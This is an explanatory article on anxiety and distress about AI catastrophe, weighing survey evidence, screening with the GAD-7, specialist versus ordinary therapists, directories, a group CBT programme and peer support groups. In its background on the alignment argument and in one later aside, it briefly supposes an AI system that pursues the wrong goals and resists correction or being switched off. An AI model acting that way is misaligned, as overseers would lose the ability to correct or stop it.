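# Therapy and counselling for anxiety about AI catastrophe

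## What the distress looks like and how common it is

AI doom anxiety is distress about the prospect that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently take the future out of human hands. Journalists and online communities use the term, but no diagnostic manual contains it. A clinician who found a disorder in someone with these fears would diagnose, for example, generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Two different groups of people have this anxiety. AI safety workers, meaning people who work, study or volunteer to reduce the risks of advanced AI, think about the danger professionally or hope to. Members of the public learn about it from the news or a friend, and some of them cannot stop thinking about it. Therapists have described the distress of AI safety workers in some detail but have written much less about that of the public.

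### The belief behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts with the several companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. If a system became far more capable than people while pursuing the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

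Some of the people best placed to know are worried about AI catastrophe, though many machine-learning scientists are not. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, recalls a statement that the Center for AI Safety published in spring 2023, asking the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Around the same time, people in Silicon Valley began asking one another for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15%.

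Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In the post, which Solnit (2026) quotes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak in measured terms to the press admit in private that they are afraid. This is one person's testimony. Still, someone can hold this belief, and dread what follows from it, without making any obvious error of reasoning that a therapist could point out.

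Two other kinds of distress are often called "AI anxiety". One is the fear of being replaced. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, keeps hearing the question "Where do I fit now?" from past clients and readers, according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. The question is painful, but it assumes that people will still have a place in the future. The other is delusional thinking that worsens during heavy chatbot use. The University of Kentucky's *The True Edge of AI Psychosis* lists the usual factors as an existing vulnerability, loneliness, broken sleep and a chatbot that agrees with whatever the person says. AI doom anxiety can develop without any chatbot use, and many sane and well-informed people share its central belief.

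### What therapists see

The fullest description comes from *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. She discussed what they told her with her guest, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. She does not name the therapists, and their account is second-hand.

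People often feel a high before the distress sets in. Rodriguez remembers one from when she first became convinced that the risks were real, and the therapists told her that this is common. Greenberg is not surprised, because knowledge that seems to matter to the fate of the world is attractive and brings a purpose and a community.

Some people live in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They stay on alert, check news sites and X compulsively, and feel that they cannot slow down because so little time is left. An impressive new model can set this off, as can an interview with someone who expects AGI sooner than they do. They also feel guilty when they rest. One person wrote to Greenberg's team that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Rodriguez traced part of her own guilt to a suspicion, which she did not enjoy admitting, that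 she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. The same reasoning also affects ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or how much to save for retirement.

Burnout is more common in people who have done the work for longer. Many repeatedly work intensely, neglect themselves, and crash. Others find the problem harder than they expected, conclude that humanity is doomed whatever they do, and stop seeing the point of the work. People also grieve, and Rodriguez suspects that much of this grief is for those who would lose the rest of their lives and those who would never be born.

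The distress can also be lonely. Patients told the therapists that friends and relatives find them alarmist or think they have joined a cult. Colleagues in the field don't always ease the loneliness, because disagreements there are often moral ones. If one researcher takes a safety job at a leading AI company and a friend thinks such jobs speed up the catastrophe, the friendship may end. *knowing too much alone*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), adds that people in this work may expect ridicule before they start to explain why it hurts. The post compares the experience to climate anxiety, which some researchers consider closer to "pre-traumatic stress", a reaction to a harm that hasn't happened yet, than to ordinary burnout.

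An earlier account covers some of the same ground. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov treats AI safety workers, and Ivanov (2023), in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, sets out six patterns with a short case for each, altered so that nobody can recognise the client. Some match what Rodriguez heard:

- Chang, who studies the inner workings of AI models, lives far from the cities where the field gathers. He has a tattoo of a paperclip, a well-known emblem of runaway AI. At his aunt's birthday party he talks about alignment, and his family is mildly curious and no more.
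- Dmitry, an undergraduate, works on AI safety or thinks about it all the time until he burns out. He doesn't understand what has happened to him, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work.

Ivanov also describes anxiety over not knowing when AGI will come or whether anyone can control it. The remaining three cases are less familiar:

- Alex is an engineer at a startup that fights ageing. He reasons that AGI will either kill everyone or cure ageing along with everything else, so he quits. He has begun to wonder whether there is any point in investing, exercising or flossing his teeth.
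- Ezra, a recent graduate, finds the people in the field intimidatingly clever. He applies to several organisations, all of which turn him down, and takes an ordinary job that makes him sad.
- Francesca, an academic computer scientist, thinks the arguments for the risk are sound. Then she sees that many eminent colleagues shrug at them, and she wonders whether she is overreacting.

Francesca can't decide how frightened she ought to be, which is almost the opposite of a sense of doom. Ezra's trouble would be familiar to anyone who has tried to enter a crowded profession. Ivanov calls these patterns highly specific to this group, but acknowledged in reply to a reader that other clients have the same problems, only much less often.

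These descriptions agree fairly well, but they may not be independent. Few therapists know the arguments about AI risk and have treated people who work on it, and Rodriguez doesn't name her sources, so Ivanov could be one of them. The therapists' reports are good evidence that these patterns exist, but they don't show how many people have them, because therapists see only the people who come to therapy.

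### Greenberg's survey

For numbers, the best available source is a survey that Greenberg's team ran for the same episode, recorded in June 2026. The team asked people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and the building of the effective altruism community about the psychological side of their work. Some questions were optional and some people dropped out along the way, so the number of answers ranged from about 60 to about 110 depending on the question. Rodriguez gives a round figure of 80 in her written summary. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45, with less than ten years in their field. From a list of difficulties, they picked these:

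| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry around the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

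The median respondent chose six difficulties. Just over half (52%) said such problems at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg gave no number for "very few", though this may be the most useful finding for someone wondering how ill they are. He interprets the results to mean that most people in these jobs find them difficult but have neither disorder.

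The most common complaints on the list are about work: trouble switching off, feeling like a fraud, and exhaustion. Early-career academics report much the same. Hopelessness and fear of death, the entries closest to doom anxiety, are near the bottom, and when Greenberg's team let people describe their difficulties in their own words, only about 9% brought up death. Even the 54% for anxiety is hard to interpret, since "worry around the work" could mean worry about extinction or about a grant application. The survey is decent evidence of strain among people in high-stakes causes, but weak evidence of how many AI safety workers live in dread of AI.

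Greenberg's survey was also voluntary, and people who struggle have more reason to answer a survey about struggling, which would tend to raise the figures. The worst affected may have already left the field, which would lower them. Greenberg did not break the results down by cause, so people who spend the day watching footage from factory farms are counted together with people who study language models. He also had no comparison group from other professions. Even a perfectly random sample of 80 people would leave the 54% uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

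Some respondents, however, said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. They had felt hopeless before they started. If that is common, the most distressed people may be those who accept the argument but have no way to act on it, and a survey of people already in the field would mostly miss them.

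### The public

So far the press has written more about people with anxiety about AI catastrophe than researchers have, but it's often unclear what the people in the stories are afraid of.

Wong's August 2025 article in The Atlantic is one of the clear cases of worry about extinction. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong that he pays nothing into a retirement account: "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects full automation before he could draw a pension, "if we're around". Wong calls the past few years terrifying for both men and sees their movement becoming more fatalistic. But Soares and Hendrycks are hardly typical, because they lead organisations that exist to prevent extinction. Declining to save for retirement also follows from the forecast, so a calm person who shared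 it might do the same.

On 1 October 2026 The New York Times quoted Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who now regularly hears fears about AI in her work. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, a digest for The Week, quotes Thompson as saying that she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and reports her remark that clients outside the technology industry feel it too. "Existential threat" could refer to death or to the loss of a livelihood, and the quotation doesn't make clear which these clients fear. Coleman also cites Mark Wilkes, a therapist who wrote in Deseret News of "techistential dread", a vertigo about whether the next advance will help people or hurt them. His term is broader still, because it covers opportunities as well as threats to human thriving. Thompson's remarks make it reasonable to think that AI now comes up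 in therapy well beyond the safety community, but they don't establish that clients outside that community are raising fears of extinction.

The published numbers have the same weakness. The most dramatic comes from *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 300 adults in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 and reported a fear of death in 96% of them, "in the context of rapid AI advancements". It also reported anxiety about meaninglessness in 93% and guilt in 88%. These figures probably don't measure fear of AI, since that would mean almost everyone has it.

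One survey of existential anxiety about AI almost certainly doesn't show how common distress about AI catastrophe is. It used a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, with thirteen yes-or-no statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each one. No statement mentions extinction. Nobody answered the questionnaire without the added words, so there is no way to tell how much of the anxiety was about AI and how much was ordinary fear of death. The scoring also inflates the totals. The two statements about death drew 271 and 185 anxious answers, yet 288 people were counted as fearing it, which suggests that one anxious answer out of two was enough.

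Other details make the survey look even less reliable. Nearly half the sample (47.7%) had not heard of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how those developments could have frightened them. And 82% answered "no" to the statement "I know life has meaning", probably because many of them misunderstood it. Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited through social media, taking whoever responded, and their paper gives three different figures for how many respondents had jobs: 193, 97 and 175. They deserve some credit for attempting the study, since they could find no earlier one of its kind in the medical literature. But the 96% should not be used as an estimate of anything to do with AI doom.

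The other figure in circulation is that one American in four feels anxious about AI. It appeared in KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), which the Seattle television station republished from Thriveworks on its website in September 2026. Thriveworks sells therapy and invites readers to book it on its own page about AI anxiety, so it has an interest in a large number, although one in four is not implausible. The bigger problem is that Thriveworks treats AI anxiety as a mixture of worries about job security, privacy, climate change and "overall existential dread", along with irritation at having AI pushed on people at work. The figure could therefore include people who resent the office chatbot as well as people who lie awake over human extinction. To count only people with AI doom anxiety, a pollster would have to ask a random sample specifically about extinction, and then ask separately how the worry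 affects their sleep and daily life, because many people think the danger is real and still sleep well.

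## Deciding whether to seek help, and whether it must be a specialist

The reason to seek help is that distress is damaging daily life, not a high p(doom) alone. People can judge this damage without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

### Signs that someone needs help

Almost anyone who takes AI risk seriously will have a bad evening after an alarming piece of news. These signs point to something more:

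- The distress has lasted for weeks, including weeks without much news about AI.
- The person regularly lies awake worrying.
- They can't concentrate on work, or they can't stop working and rest.
- They are about to make a drastic decision, such as dropping out of university or spending their savings, mainly to escape the dread.

Nobody has tested this list on people with AI doom anxiety, but most of it is ordinary clinical advice. Thriveworks, for example, suggests therapy for symptoms that disrupt work, sleep and daily life. Drastic decisions are harder to judge. A researcher who changes field after months of calm thought isn't ill, but it is more worrying when someone wants to do something irreversible while at their most distressed.

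People often miss these signs in themselves. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, the forum user makataomu (2026) describes being prone for many years to depressive feelings, suicidal thoughts and low self-esteem. makataomu, who is trying to enter AI safety from a region with few people in the field, repeatedly mistook signs of trouble for a lack of discipline and now urges others to act sooner. People who admire hard work can easily make this mistake, since someone who can't concentrate will probably respond by trying harder.

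Suicidal thoughts need urgent care, whatever the person believes about AI. People in the United States can call the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline at 988, and people elsewhere can call a local crisis line. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services. Someone who has hardly slept for days without feeling tired, or who has come to believe that an AI is sending them secret messages, also needs to see a doctor quickly, because these can be signs of mania or psychosis. None of these people should wait for a therapist who understands AI.

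### The GAD-7 questionnaire

For less urgent cases, a short questionnaire can make the judgement less vague. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, which doctors use to look for generalised anxiety disorder (GAD), a condition of persistent worry that the person can't control. People rate how often seven problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and add up the points for a total between 0 and 21. Mild anxiety starts at 5 points, moderate anxiety at 10 and severe anxiety at 15.

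Take an invented case. Maya, who is 27 and works on AI policy, has slept badly since an impressive new model came out two months ago. She answers like this:

| Problem | Maya's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling nervous or on edge | More than half the days | 2 |
| Being unable to stop worrying | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Worrying too much about various things | Several days | 1 |
| Trouble relaxing | Nearly every day | 3 |
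| Restlessness | Several days | 1 |
| Irritability | Several days | 1 |
| Fear that something awful might happen | Nearly every day | 3 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

Maya's anxiety score is at the top of the moderate band. A final question, which doesn't count towards the total, is how difficult these problems have made it to work, manage at home and get along with people. She ticks "very difficult". After two months of bad sleep, she has good reason to see a doctor or a therapist.

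Maya thinks that something awful may happen, but on the last item in the table she is rating how often that fear bothers her. A calm colleague with the same p(doom) could truthfully answer "not at all". Even without the three points from that item, Maya would score 11. The GAD-7 measures only distress, so neither her high score nor her colleague's low one is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

A score of 10 or more isn't a diagnosis either. Spitzer and colleagues compared the questionnaire with telephone interviews of 965 patients from American primary-care clinics. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 89% of the people who had GAD and 82% of those who didn't. But only 73 of the patients had GAD, so about 65 people with the disorder scored 10 or more, along with about 160 people without it. Only 29% of the high scorers therefore had GAD, and the rest had plenty of anxiety but not this disorder.

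The interviewers required six months of symptoms before they diagnosed GAD, but there is little reason to wait that long before getting help. Spitzer and colleagues cite a national survey in which people with episodes of one to five months were about as impaired as people with longer ones.

A low score can also be misleading. In the same study, about half of the patients with severe depression scores (68 of 138) scored below the severe range for anxiety. Someone who believes humanity is doomed and no longer sees a reason to get out of bed may therefore get an unremarkable score on the GAD-7. None of its seven items covers suicidal thoughts.

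### The case for a specialist

Someone who decides to get help can go to an ordinary therapist or look for a specialist, meaning a therapist who knows the arguments about AI risk and has treated people who work on it. Ivanov, a specialist, gives an example of how an ordinary therapist can fail. Bella, a newcomer to AI safety, is frightened because nobody knows how to align AGI or when it will arrive. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because she feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

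On LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, a user called Whestler described going to two therapy sessions, trying to explain the worry, and getting "nothing but blank looks". The therapist didn't dispute the fear but seemed to have no idea how to respond to it.

Even a willing therapist may need a long explanation first. A client may feel obliged to explain why more computing power makes AI more capable, or why a particular failure is plausible, before getting to the anxiety itself. This can use up most of a session, and *knowing too much alone* argues that support shouldn't require an hour of explanation. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, Ramaiz (2026) thinks the explanation probably takes the first few sessions. Ramaiz, a clinician, knows of no existing training for therapists who treat this group and is starting a free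 course.

Ivanov treats people in this field, Ramaiz is building a network of therapists for them, and *knowing too much alone* was written by a coach who works with them, so all three have a professional interest in the idea that these clients need a specialist. The coach discloses this interest and admits to knowing of no study on the question. They may still be right, but nobody has compared how clients do with specialists and with ordinary therapists.

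Whestler has nothing to sell, but the story is weaker evidence than it first seems. In later comments, Whestler described the therapist as very unresponsive and harder to talk to than a stranger at a party. Whestler had preferred several other therapists, but they were fully booked, and one reply pointed out that the less competent therapists are the ones with free appointments. This therapist would probably have been no better at helping someone with a more common problem, such as a divorce.

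Sometimes the client's values are a bigger obstacle than the subject of AI. In an earlier survey of effective altruists, six people volunteered that they had trouble finding a therapist who accepted their values or whom they could trust. Some had therapists who saw wanting to do the most good possible as a symptom. A few respondents thought they needed a therapist who shared their outlook, but one cared more about finding a good listener, and another saw a benefit in talking to an outsider.

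### What happens when a therapist asks for the evidence

The most specific argument for a specialist concerns a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that changes distress by working on thoughts and behaviour. The exercise is weighing the evidence. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Greenberg explains it with the example of someone who is upset because a friend hasn't texted back:

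1. The client says what has upset them: the friend's silence.
2. The therapist helps them find the thought underneath, perhaps "Maybe my friend doesn't like me anymore."
3. The client lists the evidence for that thought. The friend usually replies within an hour.
4. The client lists the evidence against it. The friend suggested a holiday together last week, and is in the middle of exams.
5. The client arrives at a more realistic thought, such as "My friend is probably busy", and often feels better.

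The exercise works because the client was upset by a thought they had never examined. Greenberg thinks it is "really unhelpful" for most people who worry about existential risk, because they have already examined theirs. They may have read the arguments on both sides for years. If asked to consider the evidence, they can truthfully say that they have and that it looks bad. A therapist who presses on will end up in a debate about machine learning that the client is likely to win, and the client may feel more frightened or alone afterwards, which is more or less what happened to Bella.

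The exercise can still help someone who has gone from thinking the risk is high to being certain of doom. Greenberg says that anyone who is certain is overconfident, and that hope doesn't require good odds. Eminent researchers disagree about AI risk, and nobody has a track record of predicting what happens after AGI. Even a therapist who doesn't understand neural networks can ask a client how they became certain when the experts are not.

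Suppose that a client is sure nobody will be alive in 2040 and has therefore stopped saving, exercising and seeing friends. A therapy exercise that tests this certainty might lower the client's estimate from 100% to 80%. That is still terrifying, and the therapist hasn't argued that AI is safe. But by the new estimate, the client has a one-in-five chance of needing a pension and good health, and any work on the problem might matter. The same approach can test related beliefs, such as "nothing I do makes any difference" or "I have no right to take a day off". It offers much less to someone who has carefully put the risk at 30% and is still terrified. That person isn't overconfident, so the therapist needs techniques that don't try to change the belief.

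Thriveworks gives the public similar advice in one respect. Jami Dumler, a social worker there, tells people to look out for absolute words such as "always" and "never", predictions stated as facts, and the assumption that only one outcome is possible. Dumler would change "I'll never find a job again" to "the future of my industry is uncertain". Similarly, "AI will kill us all by 2030" could become "AI might kill us all, and nobody knows when". An AI safety worker could accept that sentence because it removes the certainty without denying the risk.

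Another of Dumler's replacements is "I'm catastrophizing about something I can't control right now". This may relieve someone who fears losing a job, but an AI safety worker is likely to hear it as a dismissal, because they have reasons for expecting a catastrophe and work every day to prevent it.

Members of the public may also get more out of the full exercise. Someone who first heard predictions of AI doom last month in a frightening video may not know that many machine-learning scientists disagree with them. That person could learn something new by listing the evidence on both sides.

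### The case for an ordinary therapist

Someone replying to Whestler pointed out that some people with a high p(doom) have no anxiety or depression. If so, the belief isn't enough to cause the distress, and therapy can reduce the distress without changing the belief. Whestler partly agreed, and recalled feeling better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, although the belief had not changed. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but it fits the common-sense idea that people suffer from what they dwell on as well as from what they think is true.

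A therapist can treat insomnia, guilt about resting or compulsive news-checking without having an opinion on alignment, and a doctor can prescribe medication without one. The same reply recommended SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant also used for anxiety, on the grounds that trying them does no harm. That was too casual, since SSRIs can have side effects, and another user objected that nobody yet knew how ill Whestler was. A doctor and patient should decide together whether to try SSRIs, after a proper assessment.

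Therapists' experience with climate change also suggests that ordinary training may be enough. Clients with climate fears, like those with AI fears, are worried about a real danger that no therapist can remove. In the survey reported in *Climate change-related concerns in psychotherapy*, 78.6% of therapists considered the topic important for their work and felt that their existing skills had prepared them for it. About 78% thought that therapists should respond to such thoughts and feelings in a validating way, which means treating them as understandable. Their view differs from that of one user on Whestler's thread, who asserted that the standard treatment is to persuade these clients to stop worrying.

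These therapists rated themselves, and their clients might have rated them lower. Every therapist has also heard of climate change, whereas few could explain why an AI might resist being switched off. Still, if most therapists can take a climate scientist's dread seriously without training in climate science, many could probably do the same for an AI researcher after a short explanation.

### How much of it is ordinary job stress?

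An ordinary therapist will also do well if the client's real problem is the job, as Greenberg's survey suggests it often is. In a forum discussion of the survey, one commenter compared its results with figures for early-career academics, which the commenter had found with the help of a GPT model:

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% had trouble | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
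| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% felt lonely or isolated | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving |

The 51% figure is correct. In a 2020 Nature poll of more than 7,600 postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorates), 51% had considered leaving research because of mental-health concerns related to their work. But Nature ran the poll in June and July, during the pandemic, and six in ten respondents thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects. As in Greenberg's survey, the respondents were self-selected.

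The commenter also said the Nature poll found symptoms of anxiety disorders in 39.3% of postdocs and of depressive disorders in 26.5%. Neither figure is in Nature's editorial on the results, which reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and another 26% wanted help but had not yet sought it.

The comparison is too rough to show which group is worse off. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought about cutting back, so fewer than 45% may have thought about leaving. Someone who ticks "hopelessness or depression" on a list doesn't necessarily have clinically significant symptoms. But the numbers are close enough to undermine the idea that only the thought of human extinction could make so many people want to quit.

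Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those problems, something else must be the cause, and they need support designed for it.

The first commenter answered that a lot of work in AI safety is insecure too. Many newcomers go through fellowships of a few months and then have to apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job. MATS, a prominent research fellowship, now accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, and in one group of 18 fellows it followed up, about 17% were unemployed five months after their extension. The group was small, but the general point seems right, and month-to-month funding may be even harder to live with than a postdoc's contract. The argument applies much less to a researcher who has a permanent,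 well-paid job and still can't sleep, because fear of catastrophe explains that person's distress better.

### Therapists from the same community

Some people recommend a therapist who belongs to the AI safety community. One reply to Whestler said that it's easier "when you don't have to doompill your psychological support person", meaning convince them that doom is likely. But a therapist who is certain of doom will hardly notice that a client's certainty is excessive, and one who admires people for working every weekend may be slow to question a client who does.

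Members of the community sometimes question its mood. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggests that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels about the same as in 2025. Valentine doesn't deny that AI has advanced, but objects to the way people talk about the threat. A friend of Valentine's compared this talk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really looping. If that is right, a therapist who has been listening to the same conversation may mistake its constant urgency for a sign that something has changed. This danger is hypothetical, since there are no documented cases of a therapist making a client worse in this way. It is also avoidable, because a therapist can know the arguments about AI risk well without accepting them or belonging to the community.

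### Who should look for a specialist

The case for a specialist is strongest for someone like Bella, whose distress is mainly about the catastrophe itself and whose therapist keeps trying to correct the belief. It is also fairly strong for people whose dilemma is hard to understand without some knowledge of AI risk, such as a researcher who thinks that taking a job at a leading AI company might speed up the disaster. If no specialist is available, an ordinary therapist who is willing to take the belief as given may do nearly as well.

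People with burnout, imposter syndrome or worries about their next contract can usually start with any competent therapist, even if they work on AI safety. Members of the public who have recently become frightened can too, because they may learn something new from an ordinary CBT exercise. One bad experience, like Whestler's, is a better reason to try another therapist than to rule out all non-specialists.

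Someone with severe depression, panic attacks or obsessive-compulsive disorder should look first for a clinician experienced in treating that condition. Explaining AI risk to a specialist in obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, takes much less time than teaching an AI risk expert to treat the disorder.

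## Finding a therapist, a programme or a group

People can find an ordinary therapist through a family doctor, an insurer's directory or, in England, the NHS's free talking therapies, which don't require a doctor's referral. Those who want a specialist, or want to talk to people with the same fear, have only a few small projects to choose from. Most of these grew out of the effective altruism community and depend on volunteers and grants, so it's worth checking that they are still running.

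### Directories

The Mental Health Navigator began in October 2019, after a survey of effective altruists in which 48% of those who needed mental health care said they weren't getting it. Mental Health Navigator (2025) announced that the project had split into two sites. One, MentNav, now lists free and cheap resources for anyone. The other keeps the directory of therapists and coaches for effective altruists. Julia Wise, who has supported the project since it began, manages the directory site.

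The Mental Health Navigator has a directory of professionals recommended by community members. According to its *Mental health providers and resources*, users can sort the entries by cost, location, specialty and availability, and read reviews. Providers can't review themselves and are discouraged from asking clients for reviews. The Navigator counted 92 providers in September 2023, and a coach writing on a forum in 2026 put the number at 80. A therapist with good reviews may still know nothing about AI.

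The Psychiat-List is a similar directory from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It collects recommendations from rationalists, the community around that blog and LessWrong. The list was short and mostly covered the San Francisco Bay Area when Alexander announced it (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). A forum post still named it as a resource in August 2026, but an older guide, *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist*, warns that its prices seem out of date.

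Neither directory was built for people worried about AI. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) has the closest thing to a list of specialists, which its two compilers last updated in April 2023. They took most of the names from the Navigator and checked how familiar each person was with alignment, which left eight therapists and twelve coaches. The therapists who gave a price charged between $100 and $150 a session, and Ivanov, whose case descriptions appear earlier, charged $110. Coaches charged between nothing and $500. More than three years have passed since the update, so prices and availability have probably changed, and the list is best used as a set of names to look up.

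### Therapists, coaches and licences

A therapist treats mental health problems and in many countries needs a licence. Licensed therapists have professional training, a duty of confidentiality and a regulator that can hear complaints. A coach helps with goals, habits and decisions, and doesn't need a licence. Scammell and DivineMango advise people with more serious difficulties to see a therapist, and one coach on their list gives prospective clients the same advice.

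Job titles can be misleading. In Britain, for example, anyone may call themselves a psychotherapist, so clients there should check that the person is on a professional register. Some coaches, on the other hand, have trained as therapists.

Licences also limit where a therapist can work, even by video. In the United States, a therapist generally needs a licence in the state where the client is during the session. An agreement called PSYPACT lets qualifying psychologists treat people in most other states, but it doesn't cover every kind of therapist. One therapist on the 2023 list was licensed only in Ohio and so offered everyone else free coaching and sympathetic listening, which may be pleasant and useful but isn't treatment for depression.

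The rule is particularly awkward for newcomers to AI safety, who may move to another state or country for a three-month fellowship. They could lose their therapist just as they start a stressful job, so they should ask about this before they move.

### Rethink Wellbeing's group programme

Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, runs an online course called the CBT Lab for people "committed to doing a lot of good". Participants spend four or five hours a week reading a workbook, practising its exercises and meeting in small groups. The 90-minute meetings are weekly for the first eight weeks, with one more in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme.

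The course is free because a grant pays for it. Participants pay a deposit of $200, or less than $50 if they are short of money or live in a poorer country, and get it back if they attend at least eight meetings and complete the surveys. The registration for Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program* excluded people in acute crisis and people with no involvement in altruistic work. Someone who is frightened by the news but has no plans to work on the problem would probably not get in.

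Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, evaluated three years of the course, with 218 participants in all. They measured anxiety with the GAD-7 and depression with the PHQ-8, a similar questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. Average scores changed as follows between the start and week 12:

| Year | Depression at the start | Depression at week 12 | Change in anxiety |
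|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.8 | −1.8 |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 7.3 | −1.2 |
| 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | −2.1 |

The falls in depression were statistically significant every year, but the fall in anxiety was significant only in 2025. A two-point improvement would lower the GAD-7 score of Maya, the invented policy worker, from 14 to 12, which is still moderate anxiety.

Even that improvement may not be due to the course. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better 12 weeks later anyway. Finding out how many would have required a similar group who didn't take the course. Rethink Wellbeing's 2024 study, which it calls a "controlled clinical trial", compared versions of its own programme, and participants chose which version to join. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that the results can't show cause and effect, as do Kuhlmeier and colleagues. The best evidence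 in the course's favour is its average attendance, which was between 81% and 90%, compared with 51% for a cheaper version with only three meetings.

Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote in August 2026 that the programme could add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. The upper figure resembles one in Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024). Participants in that report said they worked 2.7 hours more each week and were about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. So about two-thirds of the "extra workday" comes from participants' impressions of their own efficiency. The calculation covers the 48 of 59 starters who completed the surveys both before the course and in week 12, and it has no comparison group. It's also doubtful that working 2.7 more hours would be good for someone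 who can't stop working.

The operations lead also said that AI safety would be one of the highest priorities for the next cohort, tentatively due to start in early or mid-November 2026. Applications closed on 5 October. There is no public confirmation that the groups started, but anyone interested can ask Rethink Wellbeing about the next round.

### Peer support groups

People who can't get into a programme like this or don't want therapy can join a peer support group. The Undenial Club, which is open to everyone, is the one most directly about AI doom. Ori Nagel started it in San Francisco as a monthly discussion. Nagel has training in peer support from a local mental health association, but the club doesn't advertise a clinician.

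The Undenial Club asks members to accept alarming forecasts and talk about how to live with them. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, who gave a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, who tells people they are "walking dead". The invitation compares such forecasts to a doctor's diagnosis of terminal cancer and rules out debate about timelines or who is right.

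The club advertised at least one video meeting on the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. An event page for a first in-person meeting lists it as cancelled. It's unclear whether the club still meets, or whether PauseAI has its own support group.

The AI Feelings Circle is a free online meeting, held every second Saturday, where three to nine people take timed turns to talk about AI without interruption. The conversation may be about jobs or AI art instead of extinction, and people who like AI are welcome. Participants can also just listen, and can sign up under an alias. The host, Linda, is a technical AI researcher who also leads groups about emotions, and volunteers moderate the sessions. Its website still has an invitation to sign up, but lists no recent dates.

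The main benefit of such groups is company. Someone whose family thinks they have joined a cult can say they are scared and get sympathy without first having to defend their beliefs about AI. A ban on debate helps with this. Groups can also meet across borders without anyone needing a licence.

The same rule could make the fear worse. A member who arrives thinking the risk is 10% will hear it compared to a terminal illness, although a patient with a 90% chance of survival would be very relieved. If someone else in the group is certain of doom, nobody is supposed to disagree. Going over the same troubles together again and again, which psychologists call co-rumination, can also bring friends closer while making them more anxious. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens in groups about AI. If someone regularly sleeps worse or reads more alarming news in the days after meetings, it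 makes sense to stop going.

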